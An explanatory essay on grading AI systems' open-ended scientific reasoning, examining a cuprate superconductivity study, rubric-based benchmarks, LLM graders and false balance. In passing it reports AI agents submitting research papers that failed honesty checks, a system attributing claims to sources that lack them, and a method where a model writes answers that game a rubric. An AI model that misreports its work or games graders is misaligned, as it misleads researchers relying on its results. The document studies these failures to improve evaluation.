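# How experts grade AI systems' open-ended scientific reasoning, and how reliable their grades are beside automated scoring

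## Grading scientific reasoning without an answer key

Researchers test AI systems on science mostly by asking questions with known answers. A specialist writes the questions and an answer key, and a program uses the key to mark each response right or wrong. This method is cheap and anyone can repeat it, but it stops working when a question has no settled answer or when a good answer is an argument several paragraphs long. In those cases, researchers have the responses scored by expert graders, who have research experience in the subject, or by automated graders, which are language models.

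Two questions from one study show where an answer key stops working. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models*, Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues (2025) asked six AI systems both questions, which came from a set that twelve physicists wrote about cuprates. These are compounds containing copper, and some of them conduct electricity without resistance at temperatures up to about −140 °C, much warmer than is possible for traditional superconductors. Research groups have pursued several competing theories of why this happens (Venugopalan and Kim, 2026, *Testing LLMs on superconductivity research questions*).

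One question was "At what level of doping does the Lifshitz transition occur in LSCO?" LSCO is a cuprate containing lanthanum, strontium, copper and oxygen. Doping it means replacing some of the lanthanum with strontium, which removes electrons from the copper-oxide layers. The remaining electrons fill the available states of motion up to a boundary called the Fermi surface. As doping increases, this boundary changes from enclosing empty states to enclosing filled ones, and that change is the Lifshitz transition. The answer is a number, so a key would need that number and a tolerance. All six systems gave satisfactory answers with concrete values.

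The other question was "What is the evidence supporting the quantum critical point scenario of cuprates?" A quantum critical point is a phase transition at absolute zero, which a material crosses when something like its doping changes, rather than its temperature. If the cuprates have one, it might explain why they are such odd metals at higher temperatures. The evidence includes electrical resistance that rises linearly with temperature, a peak in the specific heat near a particular doping, and a change in the apparent number of mobile charges. The physicists expected a comprehensive answer to cover ten such findings. An answer key doesn't help a grader decide whether a response that lists all ten but weighs them badly is better than one that lists six and weighs them well.

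### Unsolved, contested, or just hard to mark

Experts can agree on what would count as an answer to a question nobody has solved. Mathematicians have long wanted to know how small a gap between prime numbers keeps recurring, however far along the number line one goes. For more than a decade, the best result was that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 246 of each other. Julia Stadlmann lowered this to 240, and an AI model then helped lower it to 186, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model. Nobody could have put 186 in an answer key beforehand, but mathematicians already agreed that an answer would need a proof, which a competent reader can check line by line.

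A question is contested when informed specialists still disagree about the answer. The cause of high-temperature superconductivity, for example, is contested despite an enormous amount of data. In *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) started from about 180,000 publications on superconductivity, kept the most cited tenth, and with specialists' help sorted the proposed explanations into nine competing mechanisms. Many of the most common measurements are indirect enough to fit several of these mechanisms.

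The majority view would be an unreliable answer key. Cheng and colleagues caution that little support in the literature does not make a mechanism wrong. Opinion also shifted as researchers found new families of materials. One mechanism dominated early on but later competed with others, so a key based on the early majority view would have become outdated.

Other questions have a good answer, but responses to them are hard to mark. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of science problems that OpenAI built with outside specialists. One problem is to explain why chemists make a new electrically conducting polymer in two stages, how the second stage works, and what gives the material its properties. The chemist who wrote the problem supplied a full solution, and other specialists had to agree with it before the problem went into the set. But one point goes to a response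 that argues the polymer's backbone is flat, both because its building blocks are flat and because nothing crowds the chain into twisting, and the grader has to judge whether a response makes that argument or only hints at it.

Real questions mix these conditions. In the critical-point question, specialists can list the experiments but disagree about what they add up to. A grader can be strict about the list of experiments but has to be much more careful in grading the conclusions an answer draws from them.

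### Four ways to score a response

Grading with an answer key depends on the question having one correct answer, the question's writer knowing it, and the marker recognizing it in whatever form it is given. Multiple choice makes the last of these trivial. PhD-level specialists wrote GPQA, a multiple-choice test, so that a web search would not give the answers away. One question asks which of four energy differences would let a physicist tell apart two quantum states that last 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds. The states' short lifetimes blur their energies by a little under 10⁻⁶ electronvolts, and only one option, 10⁻⁴, is larger than that. According to *GPQA Diamond*, a page of results from the testing company Vals AI, a program marks each response by searching for a phrase like "answer is" followed by a letter. It ignores everything else, so a model that reaches the right letter through bad physics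 still gets the point.

A rubric is a written list of criteria, usually with points, that can give credit for the steps as well as the result. In a FrontierScience problem about waves in a plasma, deriving the condition for an instability earns 1.5 points, and recognizing which sign of a certain quantity drives the instability earns another 0.5. Using a rubric assumes that a specialist can say in advance what a good response contains, divide it into parts that a grader can check separately, and assign points that match each part's importance. A sound argument that the rubric's writer did not foresee may earn nothing. On a contested question, the writer need not decide which view is right, since "presents the main rival views" is a usable criterion. But specialists who disagree about the answer may also disagree about which views to include.

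An overall rating is a single score for the whole piece of work, or a single preference between two responses. The expert does not have to define quality beforehand, which suits new research ideas, whose merits nobody can list before reading them. This method assumes that an expert can recognize quality on reading the work and that another expert would recognize the same thing. If two experts give the same proposal a 3 and an 8, the scores do not show what they disagreed about.

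An automated grader (called "LLM-as-a-judge" in the literature) takes the place of the person who applies the grading standard, whether that standard is a key, a rubric or an overall rating. Using one assumes that the model's decisions match those a competent specialist would make on this kind of question. That is usually a small assumption when the grader compares a response with a key, but a very large one when it gives an overall rating on a contested question.

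### How an automated grader works

A program assembles a prompt from the original question, the response under test, the criteria, and scoring instructions. It sends the prompt to a language model and reads the score from the end of the model's output.

Wang and colleagues use OpenAI's GPT-5 as the grader and print both of their prompts. For short-answer problems, the only criterion is the reference answer. They instruct the model to accept any equivalent answer, such as a rearranged formula, another name for the same compound, or 6.69 where the key has 6.7. The model reasons step by step and ends with a line marking the response correct or incorrect.

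For the open-ended research problems the prompt contains a ten-point rubric instead. The model goes through it item by item, explains each decision, adds up the points, and ends with a number. Seven or more counts as a success. The researchers ran each system through the research problems 30 times and averaged the results. (GPT-5 was also one of the nine models under test, so some of the time it was grading its own work.)

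The research prompt instructs the model to make no judgments of its own and to treat the rubric as the gold standard, even where the model believes the rubric is wrong. This is reasonable, because a grader that can overrule the rubric mixes its own judgments into the score, which then depends on which model did the grading. But it also means that any error in the rubric carries over into the results.

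### Agreement is not correctness

Reliability is how consistently repeated or independent gradings of the same response give the same score. Validity is how well a score measures what it is meant to measure, such as sound reasoning. Scores can be highly reliable without being at all valid.

Early experiments on how electrons pair up in a certain class of cuprates pointed to "s-wave" pairing, which is equally strong in every direction. Later work revised that picture, but Guo and colleagues found AI systems citing the early evidence without mentioning the revision. Suppose three physicists grade four responses on this topic, giving 2 for good, 1 for acceptable and 0 for bad. All three learned the subject from the early papers and have not kept up.

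| Response | Grader A | Grader B | Grader C | Score in light of the later work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for s-wave, with full citations | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Argues for s-wave, with few citations | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gives the early evidence and the later revision | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Gives only the later view | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The graders agree on every response, but all twelve of their scores are wrong. Agreement statistics would not reveal this. Some, like Cohen's kappa, subtract the agreement that graders would reach by chance, but they don't correct for mistakes that graders share.

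Disagreement between graders is stronger evidence of error than agreement is of correctness. When a question has a settled answer and two graders give the same response a 0 and a 2, at least one of them has made a mistake. If both give it a 2, they may both be right or may have made the same mistake. Automated graders make this problem worse because running the same model again on the same prompt is an easy way to get consistent scores. If a rubric item is faulty and the model is told to follow the rubric regardless, thirty runs can all wrongly deduct the same points.

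When a scientific question is contested, careful graders can disagree because the field itself is divided. Two physicists who favor rival mechanisms might score the same response 2 and 0, each for reasons the other would consider respectable. Averaging their scores gives a 1, which neither believes is right. Recruiting graders from only one school of thought could remove the disagreement and raise reliability, but the scores would then measure how well a response fits that school.

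### Why keyed tests are running out

Grading without an answer key would matter less if tests with answer keys could still separate the best models. GPQA is the standard example of a saturated test, one on which the best models score too close to the top to be distinguished. When it came out in November 2023, GPT-4 scored 39%, against 70% for experts. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later. Most attention now goes to the "Diamond" subset, 198 questions that specialists answered correctly but no more than one in three non-specialists did. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.0% on this subset. In Vals AI's table for September 1, 2026, the top two models scored 95.45% and 95.20%. That gap is smaller than the value of one question, about half a percentage point, and some of the remaining misses may be errors in the key. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new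 models, and Artificial Analysis (2026), another independent tester, dropped it from its index of model ability that same September because it was saturated.

Harder tests with answer keys help for a time. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records that the leading models gained 30 percentage points in a single year on Humanity's Last Exam, a large collection of questions that its makers designed to be hard for AI and favorable to human experts. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced it with a refined version of 1,000 questions, HLE-Diamond, on which the best score was then 68%. Half the questions test reasoning and half test knowledge. The leader, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 78% on the reasoning half and 58% on the knowledge half, so more of the remaining room for improvement is in knowledge than in reasoning.

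CritPt v2, a set of 70 research-level physics problems, stayed difficult for even less time. At launch, seven leading models solved 30 of the problems in all five attempts, so Artificial Analysis kept only the other 40 for its index. GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on those. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) shows that a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, led on both tests by mid-November.

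Harder keyed questions also leave out much of what researchers do. Choosing what to measure next, or deciding which of two conflicting experiments to believe, doesn't produce an answer that a program can check against a key. The science tests in the current index are limited to work that can be checked this way. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, Artificial Analysis' account of its methods, lists two. One scores work by whether it passes a suite of automatic checks, and the other, CritPt v2, takes numbers, formulas or short programs as answers. Success on checkable tasks may not carry over to a job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a trial of six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, including the two that top its own index of AI capabilities.

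FrontierScience has both short-answer problems and open-ended research problems that need a rubric. GPT-5.2, the best model in its early-2026 results, scored 77% on the short-answer problems and 25% on the research problems. I would not attribute the whole gap to open-endedness, because the two sets differed in more than format. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-5.2.

The research problems typically take a specialist three to five hours, and a response that earns six of the ten points counts as a failure. The 25% figure also depends on rubrics that specialists wrote and on how GPT-5 applied them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this grading is less objective than checking a single number or expression.

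## How twelve physicists graded answers about high-temperature superconductivity

Twelve physicists wrote the questions and chose the literature for Guo and colleagues' study of the cuprates. Members of this panel then scored the six systems' answers by hand, without an automated grader. A preprint came out in November 2025, and the journal *PNAS* published the paper in 2026. The panel included some of the field's leading specialists, so the graders were about as qualified as graders can be. The preprint includes several full answers and a table of its statistical tests, so outsiders can check some of the conclusions.

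### What the physicists disagree about

Electrons repel each other, but in a superconductor they move in pairs. In ordinary superconductors, the crystal supplies the attraction. One electron slightly distorts the lattice of atoms, and the distortion draws in another electron. Cheng and colleagues note that this mechanism limits the temperature at which a material can superconduct, and that the cuprates exceed that limit. Physicists have therefore looked for another source of attraction. Magnetism is one candidate. In an undoped cuprate, neighboring electrons' spins point in opposite directions, and fluctuations of that pattern might bind electrons together once doping has broken it up. Other proposals start from waves in the density of electric charge, or from the strong repulsion between the electrons.

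Many papers on high-temperature superconductivity support more than one mechanism. Among the highly cited papers that Cheng and colleagues sorted, 5,446 gave some support to at least one mechanism, and those papers supported an average of 1.8. The researchers concede that complete consensus is hard to reach "even among our own authors".

Venugopalan and Kim, who worked on the cuprate study, say it aimed to find out whether an AI system could guide a researcher through this literature without taking sides. The scoring therefore rewards answers that present the different views fairly, so each grader must decide how much room a view should get.

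### How the study worked

The panel picked 15 review articles that together give an overview of the field, and the researchers collected the roughly 3,300 papers those reviews cite. A Gemini model labeled each paper experimental or theoretical based on its title and abstract. The experimental papers and the reviews made up a library of 1,726 sources. The panel then wrote 67 questions to test deep knowledge of the subject.

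Four of the six systems searched the open web: ChatGPT (running GPT-4o), Perplexity, Claude 3.5 and Gemini Advanced Pro 1.5. The other two worked from the library. One was NotebookLM, a Google product that answers questions about documents its user uploads. The researchers built the second using retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up relevant passages and gives them to a language model to write from.

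The custom system split each paper into short passages and converted each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For each question, it found the passages with embeddings closest to the question's and had Gemini 1.5 Flash write an answer from them, with citations. It then searched the papers' figures in a similar way and attached the five whose images and captions were closest to the question and the answer.

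The researchers collected the answers in early December 2024. In the prompts they published, they asked the systems to answer each question concisely, relying on experimental references and linking to them. They removed the systems' names before sending the answers to the panel.

Nine of the twelve experts scored the text, each taking a subset of the questions. They gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 on four criteria: balanced perspective, factual comprehensiveness, succinctness and support from evidence. Two experts scored the relevance of images, which only Perplexity and the custom system regularly supplied. Graders could also write comments. Even this simple scheme takes a lot of work, because grading six systems on 67 questions once means reading 402 answers and giving 1,608 scores on the text criteria alone.

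The researchers kept an expert's scores on a question and criterion only if that expert had scored all six systems on it. This makes the comparison fairer. If a strict physicist graded only ChatGPT's answers and a lenient one graded only Claude's, Claude would look better even if the answers were equally good. When the same person grades all six, strictness or a hard question lowers every system's scores alike. The drawbacks are that the researchers have to discard incomplete sets, and that nobody can add a seventh system later without bringing back the same experts or having new ones grade all seven.

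### What the scores showed

NotebookLM led on balance, comprehensiveness and evidence. To check whether such leads could be luck, the researchers used the Mann-Whitney U test, which puts all the scores for two systems in order and measures how far one system's tend to sit above the other's. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if the systems did not really differ. By convention, researchers call a gap significant when p is below 0.05. These are the p-values for the four text criteria:

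| Comparison | Balance | Comprehensiveness | Succinctness | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotebookLM and ChatGPT | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.003 | 0.011 |
| NotebookLM and Perplexity | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.015 | 0.036 |
| NotebookLM and Claude | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.011 | <0.001 |
| NotebookLM and Gemini | <0.001 | 0.033 | 0.24 | 0.012 |
| NotebookLM and custom system | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.25 | <0.001 |
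| Custom system and ChatGPT | 0.067 | 0.61 | 0.056 | 0.017 |
| Custom system and Perplexity | 0.014 | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.005 |
| Custom system and Claude | 0.003 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.002 |
| Custom system and Gemini | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.96 | 0.030 |

NotebookLM's lead looks solid in balance and fairly solid in comprehensiveness. According to the abstract, the systems that used the curated papers outperformed the others, "particularly in providing comprehensive and well-supported answers". But the custom system did not differ significantly from any of the four web systems in comprehensiveness, with p-values from 0.14 to 0.62.

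On evidence, the custom system differed significantly from ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gemini and Claude, but it scored below all of them except Claude. The p-values don't include directions, but a reader can infer them from each system's gap to NotebookLM, which had the highest score for evidence. The p-value is 0.011 for ChatGPT's gap and about 0.0000002 for the custom system's. The rule about complete sets gives every system the same number of scores, so the smaller p-value means the custom system must have been further behind NotebookLM than ChatGPT was. The same reasoning gives the direction for the other three.

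So the abstract's claim fits only one of the two curated systems. The abstract of a 2025 workshop version, *Testing LLM Understanding of Scientific Literature through Expert-Driven Question Answering*, was worded more carefully and describes the comparison without naming a winner.

The table reports 36 tests, and one more covers images, where the custom system beat Perplexity with a p-value of 0.00165. If none of the systems differed, about two of these 37 tests would fall below 0.05 by chance. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.00135. Eleven comparisons pass, all of them NotebookLM's. The correction is strict and the image result only just misses, but none of the custom system's advantages over the web systems passes.

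The two accounts of the study disagree about how succinct NotebookLM was. In the preprint, it is marginally more succinct than the web systems, while Venugopalan and Kim call it the least succinct of the six. The printed answers fit the second description better. NotebookLM answered one request for a concise answer with more than 500 words, including a section headed "Concise Answer to the Query".

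### Reading the answers

That long answer responded to the question about evidence for a quantum critical point, for which the physicists expected ten findings. NotebookLM set out three views. In the first, a critical point near a doping of 0.19 (19 missing electrons for every 100 copper atoms) causes the odd metallic behavior and marks the end of the "pseudogap", a condition in which the material has lost some of the states its electrons could occupy. In the second, there are at least two critical points, because in one cuprate a pattern in the electric charge ends at 0.16 and the pseudogap ends at 0.19. In the third, the critical point belongs to a hidden order that nobody has identified.

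NotebookLM's closing summary lists four kinds of evidence: the resistance, the specific heat, the number of mobile charges, and an electron scattering rate close to what may be a universal limit. The custom system's answer lists the first three and two more from cuprates doped by adding electrons. In these materials, a gap in the optical response vanishes above a critical doping, and neutron experiments find magnetic order only below that doping. The answer also includes a caveat that the evidence is less direct in the more familiar cuprates, which are doped by removing electrons.

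Even if all of these are on the physicists' list, the two answers include only four and five of its ten findings. Guo and colleagues found that the systems missed key references in the library because those references did not explicitly mention quantum critical points. A specialist makes the connection by knowing how a critical point would affect each measurement. It took specialists to write the list, but using it to spot omissions takes almost no expertise. The scores record little of this detail, since on a three-step scale an answer with four findings and one with seven could both get a 1.

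On a question about pairing symmetry, NotebookLM's main conclusion was right: the evidence favors "d-wave" pairing, whose strength varies with direction and drops to zero along certain lines. But it also reported that neutron scattering and specific heat measurements on the cuprate LSCO had found an "isotropic order parameter", which means s-wave pairing. Guo and colleagues mark the neutron claim as false, writing that neutron scattering does not probe pairing symmetry and that none of the references provided mentions it. Two of the references were not about cuprates.

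The second reason is enough to reject the claim, because NotebookLM attributed to its sources something they don't contain. The first is too sweeping, because neutron scattering can provide evidence about the pairing. A neutron passing through a crystal can flip electrons' spins and lose energy, and the energies at which this happens carry information about the superconducting state. A 1996 review, *Experimental Constraints on the Pairing State of the Cuprate Superconductors*, has a section on how neutron scattering constrains the pairing. *Low-energy incommensurate spin excitations in superconducting La₁.₈₅Sr₀.₁₅CuO₄* reports an experiment on LSCO itself, which found a magnetic response at energies well below the gap expected from conventional theory. This implied something other than ordinary s-wave pairing, although the review reports an argument that such a response is not direct evidence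 for d-wave. The neutron evidence therefore pointed away from what NotebookLM had reported. The physicists were right to reject the claim, but one of their reasons was wrong as a general statement. Outsiders can see this only because the reasons were published along with the score of 0.

The same answer includes the outdated case for s-wave pairing in electron-doped cuprates. It adds that other evidence points to d-wave pairing in some of those materials, but presents the two as rival views. Setting an outdated claim beside a current one can make an answer look balanced. The panel valued NotebookLM's effort to present competing viewpoints but found it occasionally excessive.

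The image scores also don't capture some of the systems' failures. One question was about the size of vortices, the thin tubes through which a magnetic field penetrates these superconductors. The physicists wanted a microscope image from a 2002 paper, where the scale bar shows that the disturbance around each vortex extends over a surprising 100 ångströms (ten nanometers). Neither of the systems that supplied images found it. Even when the custom system chose a relevant figure, it relied mostly on the caption, and it could not reason from the numbers in a plot.

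The experts generally found the systems surprisingly competent, but they complained that the web systems cited popular articles and presented speculative theories without caveats. They also worried about the confident tone of the answers, because a newcomer to the field would have trouble noticing a subtle mistake.

### What else could have moved the scores

The researchers instructed NotebookLM to provide a "summary of major different perspectives or points of view", and they told the custom system to act as an expert that offers different points of view from the literature. They describe no such instruction for the web systems. Balanced perspective was one of the four grading criteria, so the researchers had asked two of the systems for a quality that the physicists would grade. NotebookLM's lead over ChatGPT, Perplexity and Gemini is clearest on this criterion. The criterion also accounts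 for two of the custom system's three significant wins over a web system on the text, so the prompts probably explain some of both systems' advantage.

The library gave the curated systems two advantages, well-chosen papers and access to many that were behind paywalls. Venugopalan and Kim count 765 open-access experimental papers that the web systems could reach, fewer than half the number of sources in the library. To isolate the library's effect, the researchers would have had to run one model twice with the same prompt, with and without the library. The closest comparison in the study is between Gemini, which searched the web, and the custom system, which wrote its answers with a lighter Gemini model. The two did not differ significantly on balance, comprehensiveness or succinctness, and Gemini scored higher on evidence. Guo and colleagues conclude that access to the literature "definitively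 improved" the answers, but the study's design cannot establish that.

Removing the names may not have hidden which system wrote each answer. NotebookLM's answers open with a description of themselves as summaries "based on the provided sources", and one includes an apology for having only excerpts, which a web search tool would be unlikely to write. Graders could identify Perplexity and the custom system by their images. Anyone who had used NotebookLM might also have recognized its layout. The agenda of the Simons Foundation's *High Temperature Superconductivity (HTS) Workshop*, a meeting about building an expert system for this literature, lists two working sessions with NotebookLM. It doesn't list who attended, so this may have no bearing on the graders. Masking mattered more than usual in this study because Google researchers helped to run it, and three of the six systems were Google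 products or ran on Google's models.

The graders co-authored the paper and wrote the questions, so they were well placed to know what a full answer needs. But their scores partly measure how closely an answer matches the panel's own view of the field, and the panel had also shaped the library that the curated systems used. Panel members wrote at least four of the review articles in the preprint's bibliography, including Subir Sachdev's review of quantum phase transitions in the cuprates. Equally eminent physicists from other groups might have wanted a different list of ten findings.

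The preprint also gives no figure for inter-rater agreement, so a reader can't tell whether two of these physicists would have given the same answer the same score. Each text grader took only a subset of the questions, so there may have been too little overlap to calculate agreement. The two image graders had reviewed most of the questions, so their scores could probably have been compared.

The significance tests have a related problem, because they treat every score as independent evidence. Suppose nine experts each compare NotebookLM with ChatGPT on 15 questions, making 135 comparisons. If one expert likes answers with headings, that preference affects all 15 of that expert's comparisons. To estimate the equivalent number of independent comparisons, statisticians divide the total by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of comparisons per expert and *ρ* measures how much one expert's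 comparisons resemble each other, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely. With *m* = 15 and *ρ* = 0.2, the divisor is 3.8, so the 135 comparisons provide about as much information as 36 independent ones. If the real scores cluster like this, the reported p-values are too small.

The choice of test could also have made the p-values too large. The Mann-Whitney test doesn't account for the same expert having graded both systems on the same question. It therefore leaves in all the variation between hard and easy questions, and between strict and lenient graders, which the rule about complete sets had made it possible to remove. A paired test, which compares two systems question by question, can detect smaller gaps. NotebookLM's lead in the balance scores would probably remain significant after both changes, but the effect on the p-values between 0.01 and 0.1 is much harder to guess.

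### Grades for models that were soon out of date

Guo and colleagues' method requires a field with a finite literature and a group of world experts with time to write questions and grade answers. They acknowledge that it does not scale to other fields or even to newer models. They also tested only first replies, although several of the experts got better answers when they asked follow-up questions.

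The panel graded the answers in early 2025, and Google announced the *PNAS* paper in March 2026. Before the researchers drafted the manuscript, some of the experts had noticed that newer models handled text better, though they thought the models still could not find the right figures.

Models have since improved greatly on physics problems with checkable answers. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could solve nearly 90% of a set of unpublished research problems that each take a leading physicist about a day. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Sol scored 87.2% on CMT-Benchmark, a set of checkable problems from the group behind the cuprate study, after experts had corrected or removed the faulty items. Neither result shows whether a current model would find all ten lines of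 evidence for a quantum critical point, or recognize that an early claim about s-wave pairing is out of date. Testing this by the panel's method would require at least another 268 expert scores for each new model.

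## Writing questions and criteria for a subject on which experts disagree

Graders have to take a side before they can grade answers to "What causes high-temperature superconductivity?" Answers are easier to grade when the question is about the debate, such as what evidence supports one explanation, how proponents of rival explanations interpret the same measurements, or which experiment would distinguish between the explanations. Physicists who disagree about the cause can still agree on much of what a good answer to these questions would contain.

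The cuprate panel's question about evidence for a quantum critical point is of this kind, but its wording favors one side. Guo and colleagues list ten findings, including electrons that behave as if they were growing much heavier, kinks in ultrasound measurements, and an unusually large voltage from a temperature difference. All ten support the critical point, so an answer that also explained the evidence against it would earn no extra credit. If the question were "How strong is the case for a quantum critical point?", graders could credit evidence on both sides.

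Question writers can also avoid taking sides by setting conditions on the work instead of the result, because a scientist can say what a proper test would involve without knowing how it will come out. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists for 15 unpublished follow-ups to existing papers, mostly the scientists' own, and for the conditions each follow-up would have to meet to succeed. One project starts from the finding that people perceive a large color difference as smaller than the sum of the small steps that make it up. The task is to test whether this effect follows the eye's three types of color receptor.

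Some of the conditions concern honesty, such as whether every number in the paper traces to a logged run. Scientists in any camp would accept these conditions, and they turned out to matter most. Of the 135 papers that AI agents submitted, 114 failed the honesty conditions, and none met every condition.

### Three kinds of criterion

The safest criteria are facts that every camp accepts, such as "The resistance of LSCO rises linearly with temperature." Saying that quantum critical fluctuations cause the rise would add one camp's explanation to the measurement. Such additions are easy to miss in a long rubric, and separating explanations from measurements is hard to automate. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their system for reading the superconductivity literature does not fully separate findings from authors' interpretations.

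If a rubric consists only of facts that all camps accept, an answer that recites them and draws no conclusion would earn full marks. The choice of facts can also favor one side, since each camp has measurements it prefers to start from. One remedy is to have each camp nominate the same number of facts, then keep those that the other camps accept as true, even if they think them unimportant.

Criteria of the second kind give credit for covering the rival positions. They work better when they require evidence for each position as well as its name. "Mentions explanations based on magnetism and on charge waves" gives a point for a passing reference, whereas meeting "gives one measurement that supporters of each explanation rely on" takes some knowledge of the field. But a system can describe each position accurately without being able to judge which is stronger.

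The third kind concerns inference, meaning whether the conclusion follows from the evidence. This is closest to what people mean by scientific reasoning and the hardest to put in a rubric. If an item reads "draws a reasonable conclusion", graders have to decide what is reasonable, and will probably judge by their own position.

Automated graders have a similar problem. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports agreement among six of them on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.880 with a full rubric, 0.888 with only the official answer, and 0.628 with neither. Without that guidance, the paper says, "grading turns back into answering". A contested question has no official answer, so the grader has to decide anything the rubric leaves open.

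Graders can check some parts of an answer's reasoning without taking a side in the disagreement. They can ask whether the conclusion contradicts evidence that the answer itself cites, whether the answer considers other causes for a measurement, and whether it holds both sides to the same standard of proof. These checks catch careless reasoning but miss a consistent answer that gives a weak experiment far too much weight.

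### False balance

False balance means presenting opposing views as equally credible when the evidence clearly favors one. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), a classification of slanted news writing, traces it to journalists' wish to be fair. Presenting both sides is reasonable for matters of interpretation, but it misleads readers when one side is wrong about a checkable fact.

Coverage criteria can reward false balance. Suppose a rubric gives a point for each perspective on how electrons pair up in electron-doped cuprates. An answer that presents both the early evidence for s-wave pairing and the later evidence for d-wave pairing gets two points, one more than an answer that gives only the current view, although the second answer is the better guide to the field. A grader who knows the history might refuse the extra point, but an automated grader told to follow the rubric would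 have to award it.

The obvious fix is to leave discredited views out of the rubric, but then someone has to decide which ones those are. Majority opinion is no more reliable for this than it is as an answer key. A stricter test counts a view as discredited only when all the current camps accept the result that refuted it, so a merely unpopular mechanism would stay in the rubric. The rubric can still give credit for mentioning a discredited view if the answer also explains what changed.

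False balance also comes in degrees, which a coarse scale can hide. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested whether three language models would shift toward false balance when the user sounded skeptical of established science. An automated grader scored the answers from 0 to 3, and the scores barely changed. Finer measures of the wording showed that none of the models had shifted toward false balance, but that one, a Llama model, had roughly tripled its use of language asserting the consensus, which the scores had missed. Such language may be as unhelpful as false balance to a reader who wants reasons.

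Researchers can look for such faults before using a rubric. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) describes mixing a rubric's real criteria with plausible fake ones, such as criteria from a neighboring subject and generic statements about quality, to see whether a panel of simulated experts rates the real ones higher. In *PReMISE* (2026), a model reads the rubric and tries to write an answer that scores well but violates what the rubric is meant to measure. For a contested question, a good test would be an answer that discusses every abandoned theory respectfully, each in its own paragraph.

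### How FrontierScience loses its contested questions

The research half of FrontierScience, from January 2026, is a careful example of rubric writing. Its review process also shows why so few contested questions end up in such tests. Wang and colleagues recruited 45 scientists, all doctoral candidates, postdoctoral researchers or professors. Each wrote original problems in their own area of research, with a full-credit solution and a rubric totaling ten points.

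The guidelines required items to be independent of one another and to have specific conditions for passing, such as writing down a particular equation. A person and a model grading with the same rubric were supposed to give scores within half a point of each other. The writers also tested their drafts on OpenAI's internal models and discarded or rewrote any problem on which a model scored highly. Wang and colleagues expect that this biased the test somewhat against OpenAI's own models.

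At least two other specialists then reviewed each problem, its rubric and its solution. If a reviewer disagreed with the writer, they had to reach a consensus or drop the problem. In a final review, specialists chose 60 of the more than 200 problems to publish, with 20 each in physics, chemistry and biology. Wang and colleagues held back the rest to check later whether models had been trained on the published ones.

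Dropping problems after a disagreement removes those that reviewers object to because the field is divided, as well as those they object to because the problem is faulty. The rule makes sense if disagreement usually means that something is wrong with the problem, and it often does. When physicists audited the 50 expert-written problems in CMT-Benchmark, all of which were meant to have definite answers, Sous and colleagues had to repair 29 and exclude one.

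Requiring a writer and two reviewers to agree on a rubric could eliminate most problems on a disputed subject. Suppose specialists are evenly split between two theories, and neither side will approve a rubric that rewards the other. The writer and both reviewers all favor the same theory with probability 0.5³ + 0.5³, or one in four, so three quarters of the problems are rejected. If the split is 90 to 10, the probability rises to 0.9³ + 0.1³, or 73%. The remaining problems are no more neutral than the rejected ones. In the evenly split field, half of them would reward one theory and half the other, so a model that consistently favored one theory would lose points on half of the set.

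Real reviewers can also compromise on wording, for instance by giving the point to an answer that describes both theories. The format makes such compromises difficult, because every problem needs a solution that earns full credit, and every item needs definite conditions for passing.

The polymer problem mentioned earlier contains an item that may have survived in this way. It gives one point for proposing that two of the reagents first form a loosely bound "charge-transfer complex", which lets a weak base start the reaction. Another point is for describing how the complex then activates the polymer. The rubric calls this a "proposed" mechanism. A chemist who argued well for a different one could lose both points, and would then need at least seven of the other eight to pass.

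### When researchers write rubrics for their own projects

The benchmark *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, November 2026) relies even more on the individual specialist. Forty-two physicists made its 56 tasks from their own research. An AI agent gets a brief like one a supervisor might give at the start of a project, does the research, and hands in a paper with its numerical results. A program checks the numbers against reference values, and a second agent uses the physicist's rubric to grade the paper and the record of the work.

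The rubrics have two kinds of item. "Blockers" are requirements that a paper must meet to be scientifically valid, and failing one reduces the whole score to zero. Each of the other items gets 0, 1 or 2, and the physicist gives it a weight from 1 to 10. If *w* is an item's weight and *s* its score, then the result for a paper that passes every blocker and numerical check is

100 × Σ*ws* / (2 × Σ*w*)

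In a task about a phase transition in a chain of atoms, the items and their weights include building the right model of the chain (8), extrapolating well from short chains to long ones (8), synthesizing information (5) and grounding the work in the literature (2). With a maximum score of 2 per item, scores of 2, 1, 1 and 2 on these four items would give a weighted total of 33 out of 46, or 72%.

On a contested subject, only facts that all camps accept are safe as blockers. A paper by a physicist who favors a rival theory would lose a few points if the criterion "identifies magnetic fluctuations as the source of pairing" were a weighted item, but would score zero if it were a blocker.

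You et al. had a specialist in a related field review each task where possible. The reviewers checked that the instructions did not give away too much, that the rubric contained insight "that only someone who has conducted the research would possess", and that agents were not failing for bad reasons. They accepted 56 of 182 submissions. This process preserves unusual knowledge that a committee might have deleted, but it also preserves unusual opinions, because the person with the insight decides which papers count as key literature and which approach is natural.

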